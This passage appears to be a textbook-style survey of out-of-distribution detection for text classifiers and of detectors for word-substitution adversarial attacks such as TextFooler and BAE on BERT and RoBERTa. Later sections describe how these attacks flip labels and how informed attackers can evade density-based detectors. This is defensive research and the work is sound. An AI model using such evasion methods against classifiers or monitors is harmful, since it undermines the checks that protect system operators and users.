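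A developer who lacks OOD data can train on real text from another source or on pseudo-OOD examples, which are artificial texts or hidden vectors that stand in for OOD data. Real text is easy to download, so generating examples is worthwhile only if they are better than real text in some respect.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be uncertain about a large collection of unrelated real data. With K labels, the loss is

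loss = average of −ln p(y | x) over ID texts + λ × average of H(x′) over outliers

H(x′) = −(1/K) × sum over k of ln p(y = k | x′)

H is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the classifier's prediction. With two labels, it is 1.20 when the classifier predicts 90/10 and reaches its minimum of 0.69 at 50/50.

For text, they trained small recurrent networks on ID data and then fine-tuned them for two more passes with Wikipedia sentences as outliers and λ = 1. They tested each classifier against ten other sources, including restaurant reviews, emails and image descriptions. The table shows averages for MSP before and after outlier exposure. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID texts flagged when the detector catches 90% of OOD texts.

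| ID data | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.827 | 0.977 | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC | 0.821 | 0.993 | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST | 0.616 | 0.893 | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The method also works for likelihood scores. Hendrycks and colleagues trained language models on newspaper text and then pushed their next-token predictions on Wikipedia text towards a uniform distribution, which raises the perplexity of such text. A word-level model's average AUROC for separating newspaper text from five kinds of web text rose from 0.812 to 0.992. A character-level model improved less, from 0.775 to 0.863, and when set to detect 90% of the web text, it still wrongly flagged 89.4% of the newspaper text.

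The outliers had to be varied, but they did not have to resemble the OOD text in the test. When the researchers exposed a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs to 10 classes from CIFAR-100, the area under its precision–recall curve was 0.785. The area rose to 0.851 with 30 classes and hardly changed with more. The source of the outliers mattered less for text, since replacing Wikipedia with Project Gutenberg books changed the average AUROC for SST from 0.893 to 0.901.

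Crude artificial outliers did not help classifiers detect OOD data. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to ID images and used them as outliers, the classifier soon memorised the pattern of the noise and detected new OOD images no better than before. Hu and Khan got the same result with sentences made of randomly chosen words. A classifier can learn to recognise random words without learning anything about real text such as book reviews.

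Hu and Khan also tried outlier exposure on BERT, so it can be compared with the generated off-manifold points of Kong and colleagues. Averaged over the same five OOD datasets, Wikipedia outliers gave an AUROC of 0.986 for 20 Newsgroups, 0.953 for TREC and 0.867 for SST, all higher than with the manifold terms. The generated points were clearly better only when SST was the ID data and IMDB the OOD data, with an AUROC of 0.939 against 0.835. This again suggests that generated examples are most useful where unfamiliar text closely resembles the training data.

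### Examples at the edge of the data

In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) set out to generate out-of-distribution examples close to the training data. They show why with two clusters of points on a plane, one for each class. They trained a classifier to be uncertain about 100 points scattered over a square with sides of 100 units, but it remained overconfident close to the clusters. When they instead drew the 100 points from a square with sides of 40 units around the clusters, the classifier became uncertain everywhere outside the clusters, including the parts of the large square where it had seen no points.

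In the large square, each point has to cover 100 square units, compared with 16 in the small one. This ratio grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, the larger box has over 9,000 times the volume of the smaller one, and hidden vectors of text have hundreds of dimensions.

To produce points near the data, Lee and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into artificial examples, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an example is real. ("Adversarial" refers here to the contest between the networks, and the outputs need not be adversarial examples.) An ordinary GAN would learn to imitate the ID data, so Lee and colleagues added a term that rewards examples the classifier is unsure about:

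generator loss = average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) + β × average of KL(uniform, p(y | G(z)))

The generator lowers the left-hand term by making its examples look real and the right-hand term by making the classifier's prediction uniform. Examples on the edge of the ID data keep both terms low. The classifier trains at the same time, with its usual loss on ID data plus the same KL term on the generated examples. This KL term equals H minus the constant ln K, so training the classifier this way is in effect outlier exposure with generated outliers.

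The experiments used images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the detector caught 39.1% of scene photographs for a CIFAR-10 classifier, up from 14.0%, and 98.9% for a classifier of house numbers, up from 46.3%. However, Lee and colleagues chose β and other settings using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, which a developer without OOD data could not do.

Hendrycks and colleagues reran the method with its default settings and one model for all OOD datasets. For CIFAR-10, the GAN raised the average AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.896, and it increased the false alarm rate at 95% detection from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network with real outliers then raised the AUROC to 0.972. They did not try the GAN on text because GANs could not reliably generate it.

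### GANs for dialogue requests

Text is harder for a GAN because the generator learns from gradients that pass back through the discriminator, and gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of a word. Lang and colleagues describe how Ryu and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by building a GAN on the hidden vectors of supported requests instead of their words. The discriminator is then the detector, since it gives low scores to requests unlike the supported ones.

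This detector is closely related to a likelihood ratio. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(h) = p_in(h) / [p_in(h) + p_G(h)]

where p_G is the distribution of the generated vectors. The generator therefore plays the part of the reference model. But if it imitates the ID data perfectly, p_G equals p_in and D is 0.5 for every such vector, which makes the detector useless. The method depends on the generator being good enough to stay near the data but not good enough to match it.

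Zheng, Chen and Huang generated actual sentences. *OodGAN* (Marek, Auvray and colleagues, 2021) describes their system and an attempt to reproduce it. An autoencoder learns to compress a request into a short vector and reconstruct the words from it. A GAN generates new vectors, a classifier of supported requests steers them away from the known classes, and the autoencoder turns them into text. The detector then trains with the ordinary loss on real requests and, as in Kong and colleagues' off-manifold training, with negative entropy as the loss on the generated ones.

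Zheng and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.954 on CLINC150, but Marek and colleagues reached only 0.888 when they reimplemented the method. Marek and colleagues blame the autoencoder, which they say reconstructed just 0.37% of tokens correctly. If that figure is not a misprint, the autoencoder had learned almost nothing, so the result is weak evidence against the original design. The false-positive rates in the two papers are probably not comparable either. The reported areas under the precision–recall curve suggest that Zheng and colleagues treated in-distribution text as the positive class, while Marek and colleagues treated out-of-distribution text as positive.

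OodGAN dispenses with the autoencoder. Its generator writes a sentence word by word, and it learns from rewards given to the finished sentence, so no gradient has to pass through the choice of words. One reward is the discriminator's probability that the sentence is real. The other is the entropy of a separate classifier's prediction, which is high when the sentence fits no known class in particular. Suppose an application supports four kinds of request, so that the entropy is at most 1.39 nats. The rewards might look like this:

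| Generated sentence | Probability of being real | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Set an alarm for seven | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Seven the pot of set | 0.05 | 1.30 |
| Set a pot of coffee for seven | 0.70 | 1.10 |

Only the request for coffee scores high on both rewards. Adding the two rewards made training unstable, and in some runs the generator collapsed into repeating one sentence that was highly ambiguous to the classifier. Marek and colleagues got more stable results by optimising for one reward and then the other on each batch. They also had to filter out duplicates and sentences too similar to real requests.

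They generated as many sentences as there were training requests and used them to train a detector with the same two losses as before. Compared with their reimplementation of the older system, OodGAN cut the false-alarm rate at 95% detection by about 65% on ROSTD and 28% on CLINC150. These relative gains are partly due to a weak baseline, since the reimplementation performed much worse than the system did in the original paper. On ROSTD, OodGAN also beat the likelihood-ratio method of Gangal and colleagues by about 5 percentage points.

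A more basic drawback of the entropy reward is that it favours sentences the classifier is already unsure about, while the requests that cause trouble are the ones it misclassifies confidently. If the phrase "set … for seven" led the classifier to give the coffee request a 97% probability of being about alarms, the entropy would be only about 0.17 nats, and the generator would learn to avoid the sentence most useful for training the detector.

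### Turning an attack into a generator

Choi, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *OutFlip*, look for precisely those confident mistakes. They adapted HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to find the word replacement that raises a classifier's loss most while preserving the meaning. OutFlip reverses both aims. It changes the meaning of a sentence but keeps the loss low, so that the classifier still gives the old label with confidence. The procedure is as follows:

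1. Find the most important word in each training sentence, the one whose removal most lowers the classifier's raw score for the correct class.
2. For each class, list the five words that are most often the most important. Skip any sentence whose important word is not on the list.
3. Estimate how much each word in the vocabulary would change the loss if it replaced the important word, and keep the 1% with the lowest values.
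4. Discard candidates whose embeddings are too similar to that of the original word, and choose one of the rest at random.
5. Keep the new sentence only if the classifier still gives it the old label.

The estimate in the third step is the gradient of the loss multiplied by the change in the embedding. In the earlier one-word review, "superb" had the embedding (1, 0.5) and the gradient was (−0.36, 0.18). Suppose "taxable" has the embedding (0.6, −1.0). The estimated change in the loss is −0.36 × (−0.4) + 0.18 × (−1.5), or about −0.13, so the loss should fall. It does, because the classifier gives "taxable" a 0.90 probability of being a favourable review, compared with 0.82 for "superb". The cosine similarity between the two words is 0.08, below the limit of 0.3 that Choi and colleagues used. "Splendid", with a similarity of 0.99, would exceed the limit, which is meant to exclude words that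 could leave the review's meaning unchanged.

Choi and colleagues add the generated sentences to the training data as an additional class, "unknown", and retrain the classifier with the ordinary classification loss. They repeat this procedure, usually for three rounds. An existing detector can then check any text that the retrained classifier still assigns to a known class.

They tested this on SNIPS, ATIS (English requests about air travel) and Kakao (Korean requests), withholding some classes from training each time. The table gives the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the known classes and the unknown class. The LMCL detector trains the classifier to keep its classes far apart, then flags texts whose hidden vectors lie in sparse regions. All results are for CNN classifiers.

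| Dataset and share of classes known | MSP | MSP with OutFlip | LMCL | LMCL with OutFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, 25% | 34.2 | 78.0 | 61.5 | 81.0 |
| SNIPS, 75% | 73.1 | 89.7 | 88.3 | 90.1 |
| ATIS, 25% | 64.6 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 74.1 |
| ATIS, 75% | 62.0 | 62.4 | 68.7 | 68.8 |
| Kakao, 25% | 66.2 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 81.8 |
| Kakao, 75% | 89.6 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 85.7 |

The largest gain, 44 points for MSP on SNIPS, is misleading. It was measured with only a quarter of the seven SNIPS classes known, or about two. Choi and colleagues flagged a text when its top probability was below 0.5, which cannot happen with two classes, so the baseline could not flag anything. OutFlip improved LMCL, a fairer comparison, by 19.5 points in the same setting, but by less than 2 points when half or more of the classes were known.

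On Kakao, OutFlip made both detectors worse when most classes were known. Choi and colleagues attribute this to poor Korean word embeddings, which scored only 51% on word analogies, compared with 83% for the English embeddings. If the embeddings represent similarity inaccurately, a replacement may mean the same as the original word, and the classifier then learns to reject a supported request.

The generated sentences also helped other models. With 75% of classes known, adding the sentences made with the CNN to the training data of the smaller version of BERT raised its score on SNIPS from 70.5 to 86.9, but hardly changed its score on ATIS (72.6 and 72.5).

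### Changing hidden vectors

When a developer has a handful of real OOD texts, Zeng and colleagues (2021) offer a way to make more of them. As Lang and colleagues describe the method, it leaves the words alone and adds worst-case perturbations to hidden vectors. The training loss rewards high entropy on OOD examples, so the worst perturbation is the one that makes the classifier most confident:

min over θ of the average over OOD vectors h of [ max over small δ of −H(p(y | h + δ)) ]

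where H now stands for entropy. If the classifier gives a request for meal vouchers a 50/50 prediction but a slightly different vector a 90/10 prediction, training concentrates on the latter. Kong and colleagues' off-manifold points start from ID text and may still represent ID text after a small step. A small step from a real OOD text should usually remain OOD, so the target is more trustworthy. But the new vectors stay close to the original examples, so a few voucher requests cannot prepare the classifier for questions about lost luggage.

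A simpler generator needs neither OOD texts nor gradients. Zhan and colleagues (2021), whom Lang and colleagues also cite, mix the hidden vectors of two ID texts from different classes:

h_new = a × h_i + (1 − a) × h_j

where a lies between 0 and 1. Lang and colleagues report that such methods perform well and require little computation.

Mixing can produce examples that lie between classes, but not examples outside the region enclosed by the training texts. In the earlier example with two-number vectors, the second number of every training review was 0.5 or −0.5. Any mixture of these reviews has a second number between −0.5 and 0.5, so no mixture can resemble the unfamiliar text at (4, 2). The midpoint between a favourable and an unfavourable review is also a doubtful OOD example, because a real review with mixed opinions might have a similar vector.

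### Masking words and writing new text

Other methods edit the words that identify a class. According to Lang and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2023) hide these words one after another, so "Book a flight to Boston" might lose "flight" and then "Boston". Shu and colleagues (2021) use a pretrained language model to turn ID texts into OOD ones, so the same request might become "Book a table in Boston". Both approaches change the semantic features but keep most of the background features, so they should help with new classes but do little for a film-review classifier that receives book reviews.

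Lang and colleagues think that changing words in this way can produce good OOD examples if the results are carefully filtered. They also suggest that large language models could write varied, high-quality OOD training data, but the work they cite is about expanding training sets in general and doesn't test this use. The idea is attractive because a language model could be given the same instructions as the annotators who wrote the OOD sentences in ROSTD.

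The classifier might learn to recognise machine writing instead of unsupported requests. Shen and colleagues found that a classifier can separate human from machine text well on familiar domains. If all the OOD examples come from a language model and all the ID examples from people, the classifier could tell them apart by style alone. A developer could have the same model paraphrase the supported requests too, so that style no longer distinguishes the two sets.

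Real sentences can also serve this purpose. Li and colleagues (2021) train one classifier per known class, leaving out a different class each time, so that every classifier has real text from a class it does not know. This text is fluent and close to the ID data, but it covers only topics the developer had already thought of.

### Close enough to teach, far enough to be safe

All these methods have to place their examples at a suitable distance from the ID data. Distant examples are easy to recognise and may teach the classifier only a superficial cue. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on Wikipedia outliers produced much better detectors when the outliers were first processed to bring them closer to the ID text. Without this processing, the network could rely on simple differences between the two sources.

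Generated examples that are too close to ordinary text can damage the classifier's performance on that text. Choi and colleagues checked 200 of OutFlip's sentences for ATIS and found that 14 were not valid OOD examples. In one, replacing "fare" with "airplane" turned a request for the cheapest fare into a request for a flight, which the system also supported. The classifier wrongly labelled the new sentence as a fare request, so the final check did not remove it. Twelve of the other errors arose because the procedure misidentified which words were important to the class. "Denver", for example, appeared in 797 of 4,334 flight requests, so the procedure could wrongly treat it as a sign of that class.

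An error rate of 7% matters most for rare classes. One ATIS class has only six training examples, so if two generated sentences labelled "unknown" really belong to it, a quarter of all its examples are mislabelled. Allowing more similar replacement words made OutFlip's sentences harder to detect but also increased the errors. The classifier still performed well on SNIPS, whose classes are large and balanced, but its score on ATIS fell when many classes were known.

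Even well-placed examples may not represent the OOD text a detector later receives. Lee and colleagues suspected that uncertainty learned at the edge of the ID data would spread outwards, as it did in their two-dimensional example. Hendrycks and colleagues found some evidence against relying on this. When they gave difficult outliers more weight, detection of the hardest OOD images improved, but detection of images such as noise got slightly worse.

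Real outliers can have the same problem. When Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about house numbers, it detected 99.8% of new house-number images but only 10.5% of the scene photographs, down from 14.0% without this training. In Hu and Khan's BERT experiments with TREC questions as ID data, a detector trained with Wikipedia outliers still had a false-alarm rate of 89.2% when set to detect 90% of OOD image descriptions.

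OutFlip shows why success on generated examples is a poor guide to performance on real requests. For SNIPS, each round produced fewer sentences that fooled the classifier, from about 4,900 in the first to about 2,000 in the fourth. The classifier was clearly learning to reject OutFlip's sentences, many of which are ungrammatical, but the decline alone does not show that it could reject a fluent request for something the system does not support. A developer needs to test that with real requests that were not used to train the classifier or choose its settings.

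## Do the same detectors catch unfamiliar and adversarial text?

A film-review classifier may receive out-of-distribution (OOD) text, such as a book review, or adversarial text, such as a film review in which someone has swapped a few words to flip the classifier's label. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, argue that these inputs need different responses. The classifier should not label OOD text. If the text is adversarial, the system can try to undo the changes and label the result, and its developer will want to know about the attack. A system can't choose between these responses if its detector only distinguishes normal from abnormal text.

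### Differences between layers

Chiang and Lee studied classifiers fine-tuned from BERT and RoBERTa. Their ID datasets were IMDB and SST-2, which contain film reviews, and AG News, which contains news articles on four topics. For each one, the other two and Yelp reviews served as OOD data. The adversarial texts came from a benchmark in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022). It contains the output of four attacks that replace words with synonyms until the predicted label changes: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj, a stricter version of TextFooler.

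Each test used 500 ID, 500 OOD and 500 adversarial texts, except that some adversarial sets for TF-adj were much smaller because that attack rarely succeeds. The TF-adj set for the BERT classifier of SST-2 reviews had only 40 texts. No adversarial text was an altered copy of an ID text in the same test.

Vocabulary alone did not separate in-distribution (ID), out-of-distribution (OOD) and adversarial texts. Chiang and Lee measured how similar each text's weighted word counts were to the average of the training data. Adversarial texts scored about the same as ID texts, since the attacks changed less than a quarter of the words. OOD texts usually scored lower, but IMDB reviews were sometimes closer to the AG News training data than new AG News articles were.

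The hidden vectors gave clearer results. Chiang and Lee fitted the Gaussian model used for Mahalanobis distance to each of the 12 layers, using 4,000 training texts per class, and scored each new text by its log density under the best-fitting class. OOD text looked abnormal from the first layer. The second layer separated it best from ID text, with an AUROC of about 0.85 even for the hardest pair of datasets. In deeper layers, some OOD texts became more similar to ID texts.

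Adversarial text followed the opposite pattern. It was almost indistinguishable from ID text in the first nine layers and began to look abnormal at about the tenth. The last layer usually separated it best, with an AUROC of at least 0.8 for TextFooler and PWWS and at least 0.7 for BAE. A plausible reason is that early layers mostly represent individual words, while later layers combine them into features that determine the label. If so, early layers can detect a book review by its different words, but an altered film review keeps most of its words and differs mainly in the label the model assigns.

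The classifiers were also less confident on adversarial text than on ID text. Their top probability was mostly near 1 for ID text, but for adversarial text it ranged from 1 down to an even split between the labels. For OOD text, their confidence depended on the pair of datasets and was sometimes as high as for ID text.

### Why a swap changes the label but not the likelihood

An invented example shows how one synonym can affect the two scores so differently. Suppose a 160-token film review includes the sentence "The acting is superb". The classifier adds up a score for each word and labels the review favourable if the total is above 0. An attacker replaces "superb" with "striking", which raises the word's surprisal under the language model by 4 nats and lowers the classifier's total by 1.7.

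| | With "superb" | With "striking" |
|---|---|---|
| Total negative log-likelihood (nats) | 560 | 564 |
| Average per token (nats) | 3.500 | 3.525 |
| Perplexity | 33.1 | 34.0 |
| Classifier's total score | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Probability of "favourable" | 0.71 | 0.31 |

With the earlier standard deviation of 3 nats per token, the average over 160 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.24, and the swap changes the average by only a tenth of that. All 160 tokens count equally towards perplexity, but the label depends mostly on a few opinion words, which attacks target.

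Real attacks often change more words, which makes them easier to detect with perplexity. If the attacker replaced 16 words and each replacement added 4 nats, the average would rise by 0.4 nats, or 1.7 standard deviations. With normally distributed scores, the AUROC would be about 0.88.

Yoo and colleagues report results both above and below that figure. On IMDB, AG News and SST-2, GPT-2's perplexity separated adversarial from ordinary text with AUROCs from 0.653 to 0.918. The AUROC never exceeded 0.75 for BAE, which uses a language model to choose words that fit the context, or for TF-adj, which has stricter rules on similarity. Perplexity therefore responds to word swaps, but it responds least when the swaps are most fluent.

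The table combines results from three studies to compare perplexity and MSP on both kinds of anomaly. It shows AUROC with SST-2 as the ID data and RoBERTa as the classifier. The Yelp and IMDB figures come from Arora and colleagues. For the two attacks, the perplexity figures come from Yoo and colleagues and the MSP figures from Chiang and Lee.

| Text to detect | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.987 | 0.575 |
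| IMDB reviews | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| TextFooler attacks | 0.750 | 0.91 |
| BAE attacks | 0.653 | 0.78 |

Perplexity detects the OOD reviews much better than MSP does, but MSP is much better at detecting the attacks. The studies used different samples, and Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their GPT-2 on the ID text, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a complete reversal.

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) treats adversarial text as one type of OOD text. It suggests that density methods, which work well on background shift, may also defend against "black-box" attacks, which it defines as attacks that use no information about the model beyond its final predictions. One example is paraphrasing a text in another style, which can change most of the wording, so a density method may well detect it. The survey places TextFooler in a different group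 because it uses the classifier's output probabilities, and the results above show that the suggestion does not extend reliably to synonym swaps.

### Two detectors in sequence

Chiang and Lee turned their observations into a detector with two stages:

1. Compute the log density of the text's hidden vector in the second layer. If it is below a threshold, report the text as OOD.
2. Otherwise, check the classifier's top probability. If it is below a second threshold, report the text as adversarial, and if not, accept it as ID.

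The order of the stages matters because classifiers also have low confidence on some OOD texts, which the second stage would misclassify as attacks. The table shows AUROC for BERT, with first-stage results given as a range over the three OOD datasets.

| ID data | Stage 1 | Stage 2, TextFooler | Stage 2, PWWS | Stage 2, BAE | Stage 2, TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.96–1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
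| SST-2 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| AG News | 0.86–0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Chiang and Lee calculated the second-stage figures as if the first stage had already removed every OOD text, which is optimistic for AG News. They also ran the stages together, setting each threshold to flag 5% of held-out ID texts. The detector then assigned between 53.3% and 91.8% of texts to the correct one of the three groups, depending on the test. The highest figure comes from a test with only 40 adversarial texts among about 1,040, where a detector that never recognised an attack could have scored 96%. Among the tests with 500 texts of each kind, the best result was 91.4%.

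The detector caught few TF-adj texts on IMDB, despite an AUROC of 0.82. In the TF-adj tests with IMDB as the ID data and either SST-2 or AG News as the OOD data, it classified 72.2% of texts correctly. The first stage separated these OOD texts almost perfectly. If it caught them all, and the two thresholds each rejected 5% of ID texts, leaving about 90% accepted, then the detector must have recognised only about 26% of the TF-adj texts to score 72.2% overall.

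The tests also leave out two cases that matter in practice. One is text from a new class but the same source as the ID data. For example, a request for meal vouchers resembles the flight requests around it, so its vector in an early layer may look normal. If the classifier were then unsure of the label, the second stage would report an honest customer as an attacker. The other is ID text that the classifier mislabels without an attack, such as a difficult review. The ID test set included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the second stage never had to distinguish such mistakes from attacks.

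### A more careful density

Yoo and colleagues tried to detect word-level attacks by estimating the density of last-layer vectors. Their method, robust density estimation (RDE), fits one Gaussian per class, each with its own covariance matrix, and makes two changes to the usual procedure.

The first change reduces the influence of directions in which the training vectors hardly vary. In BERT and RoBERTa, some of these variances were as small as 10^−12, so tiny errors in those directions can dominate the score. Yoo and colleagues therefore used kernel PCA, a nonlinear way of compressing data, to reduce each 768-number vector to the 100 combinations that capture the most variation.

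The second change deals with unusual training texts, which stretch the fitted Gaussian. The minimum covariance determinant method searches for a compact subset of the training vectors and fits the Gaussian to that subset alone. For example, if five training texts have the one-dimensional vectors 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0, their mean is 1.8 and their standard deviation is 1.6, so a new text at 2.0 looks ordinary. Without the 5.0, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so the same text is 14 standard deviations from the mean.

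The table compares RDE with perplexity and with a Gaussian fitted in the usual way. It shows AUROC for BERT classifiers.

| ID data | Attack | Perplexity | Ordinary Gaussian | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 0.769 | 0.945 | 0.977 |
| IMDB | TF-adj | 0.679 | 0.953 | 0.987 |
| AG News | BAE | 0.730 | 0.928 | 0.969 |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 0.731 | 0.798 | 0.877 |
| SST-2 | BAE | 0.670 | 0.768 | 0.810 |

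RDE had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier, and it needed no adversarial examples for training. All the methods did worse on SST-2. Yoo and colleagues suggest this may be because its reviews are short, with a median of 16 words.

Chiang and Lee describe MSP as simpler than RDE and equally powerful. The scores support equal power for TextFooler on IMDB, where MSP scored 0.98, but not for TF-adj on IMDB, where it scored 0.82 against RDE's 0.987, or for BAE on SST-2, where it scored 0.75 against 0.810. The two papers sampled the benchmark differently, so small differences between their scores mean little.

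### Confident mistakes

Adversarial texts may get low-confidence predictions only because attacks usually stop as soon as the label changes. This leaves most of the texts near the decision boundary, where the two leading labels have similar probabilities. *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that RDE mostly caught texts of this kind and missed adversarial texts with a large gap between the two probabilities. RDE was partly detecting low confidence, which a genuine but ambiguous review can also cause.

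To test this, Yin and colleagues built "far-boundary" examples, in which the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9 (0.7 for an NLI dataset). Human raters judged that these preserved the original meaning about as well as ordinary adversarial examples, with average ratings of 3.90 and 3.96 out of 5 on SST-2.

Their detector, ADDMU, looks for signs of uncertainty that remain when the top probability is high. It combines two measurements. For the first, it runs the classifier ten times on the same text with dropout, which switches off a random 20% of the hidden units each time, and measures how much the predictions vary:

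MU(x) = average over labels k of [ variance of p(y = k | x) across the ten runs ]

For the second, it leaves the classifier alone and masks random tokens of the text. With ŷ as the label predicted for the original text, the score is

DU(x) = average over masked copies x_i of [ 1 − p(y = ŷ | x_i) ]

For most tasks, Yin and colleagues used 100 copies, 25 each with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the tokens masked. They call MU "model uncertainty" and DU "data uncertainty", but DU measures how fragile a prediction is, and a high value does not mean the text itself is ambiguous.

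MU and DU have different scales, so ADDMU converts each to a p-value, the share of ordinary texts with a value at least as high. It then adds the logarithms:

ln q(x) = ln q_MU(x) + ln q_DU(x)

A low q suggests an adversarial text. For example, suppose a classifier calls an altered review favourable with a probability of 0.92, the only number MSP would use. Four dropout runs (instead of ten, to keep the sums short) give "favourable" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. The variance is 0.04 for each of the two labels, so MU is 0.04. Four masked copies give 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, so DU is 0.45. If 8% of ordinary reviews have an MU that high and 5% have a DU that high, q is 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.004.

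The table shows AUROC for BERT on ordinary and far-boundary examples.

| Dataset and attack | Examples | Perplexity | MSP | RDE | ADDMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | Ordinary | 0.724 | 0.880 | 0.865 | 0.888 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | Far-boundary | 0.806 | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.880 |
| SST-2, BAE | Ordinary | 0.662 | 0.790 | 0.793 | 0.823 |
| SST-2, BAE | Far-boundary | 0.705 | 0.704 | 0.725 | 0.846 |
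| AG News, TextFooler | Ordinary | 0.911 | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.986 |
| AG News, TextFooler | Far-boundary | 0.939 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.978 |

MSP and RDE did worse on far-boundary examples than on ordinary ones, while ADDMU did about the same or better. Perplexity did better in all three cases, probably because it takes more or stranger substitutions to make the classifier confident in the wrong label. Averaged across all datasets and attacks, ADDMU's AUROC was 3.6 points higher than earlier methods' on ordinary examples and 6.0 points higher on far-boundary ones.

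Yin and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that existing detectors did worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. They base this claim on F1 scores below 50%, at a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary texts. Flagging texts at random would give an F1 of 17% at that threshold, whereas RDE had 45% for TextFooler on SST-2. The comparison also favored ADDMU, because they tuned its settings on attacked validation texts but used RDE with its published settings. ADDMU is also slower, because it runs the classifier 110 times instead of once.

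Some of the texts that ADDMU missed were not adversarial. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel the altered reviews. For BAE texts from SST-2, people chose the opposite of the original label for 59.7% of those ADDMU missed and 13.6% of those it detected. In one missed text, the attack had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". The classifier was right to change its label, so flagging the text would have been a mistake. This fits Hauser and colleagues' finding that most word substitutions do not preserve meaning, and it implies that detection rates on such benchmarks are somewhat too low.

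### Scores for altered words

Other detectors look for traces of the substitution itself. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a network pretrained to find tokens that another model had replaced. The method masks the five tokens that ELECTRA rates as most likely to be replacements, and its score is the square of the resulting change in the classifier's confidence. In one case, the classifier labelled an altered sports story as science and technology with a probability of 0.63. After masking, it gave sports a probability of 0.98, so the probability of the wrong label had fallen by at least 0.61. The score was therefore at least 0.37, far above the threshold of 0.09.

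On Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, this method's AUROC ranged from 0.965 to 0.989 across the four attacks on IMDB, AG News and Yelp, compared with 0.627 to 0.886 for perplexity. Most texts in that benchmark lie near the decision boundary, where masking a few words easily restores the original label, so the method may do less well on texts that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. It should also detect OOD text poorly, because a genuine book review contains no replaced words, and masking five of its words would usually change the classifier's answer very little.

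Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, found that the instability extends beyond the altered words. They masked one word at a time and measured how far the text's last-layer vector moved. It moved about 1.9 times as far for adversarial texts as for ordinary ones, and the ratio was almost the same whether they masked the most important words or random ones. This agrees with the finding that adversarial text looks abnormal in the last layers, but it does not show whether OOD text is similarly unstable.

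### Informed attackers and separate tests

All of these scores are easier to achieve against an attacker who ignores the detector. Yoo and colleagues also tested TextFooler attacks by someone who knew roughly how RDE worked. For BERT on IMDB, RDE's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.947, while that of perplexity rose from 0.769 to 0.790. An attacker with full access to the model could evade RDE, but the resulting texts had more grammatical errors and strayed further from the original meaning. Published detectors have often failed against attackers who knew about them, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) showed for images. OOD text doesn't pose this problem, because a customer who sends a book review isn't trying to evade the detector.

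A text can be abnormal because it has unusual words, an unusual hidden vector in the last layer or a fragile label. Any of these can occur without the others, so a better score for one may not detect the others. A score validated on OOD text therefore needs a separate test on adversarial text, and vice versa.

A test set that mixes both kinds of text can hide a detector's weakness on one of them, because the combined score depends on the proportions. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on OOD text and 0.60 on adversarial text. With 900 OOD texts and 100 adversarial ones, its combined AUROC is 0.95 (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60), even though it hardly recognises attacks. With equal numbers of each, the combined AUROC would be 0.80.

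## Which method suits which situation?

The choice of detector depends first on the available data. Lang and colleagues group methods by whether the developer has OOD text, only labelled ID text, or only unlabelled ID text.

### Start with the data

When a developer has many OOD examples, ordinary classification is the simplest method. The developer can add an "unsupported" class to the existing classes or train a separate model to tell ID from OOD text. Outlier exposure is another way to use the same examples.

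When only labelled ID text is available, the options include MSP, Mahalanobis distance and training on pseudo-OOD examples. Lang and colleagues describe this setting as the main focus of research. The labels don't have to be very detailed. When Podolskiy and colleagues merged the 12 classes of ROSTD into 3 broad ones, Mahalanobis distance with RoBERTa kept its AUROC of 0.998.

Without labels, a developer can use perplexity, a likelihood ratio or the distance from a single centre. Researchers have rarely studied this case for text, although it is common when the system's task is not classification.

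Many developers can quickly collect some OOD examples. If 2% of a system's messages are OOD, reading 1,000 messages will turn up about 20 examples and take less than three hours at ten seconds per message. Twenty examples are too few to train on, but developers can use them to spot a useless detector. They are also too few to measure a good detector precisely, because one that catches 19 of the 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

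### How many alarms are false?

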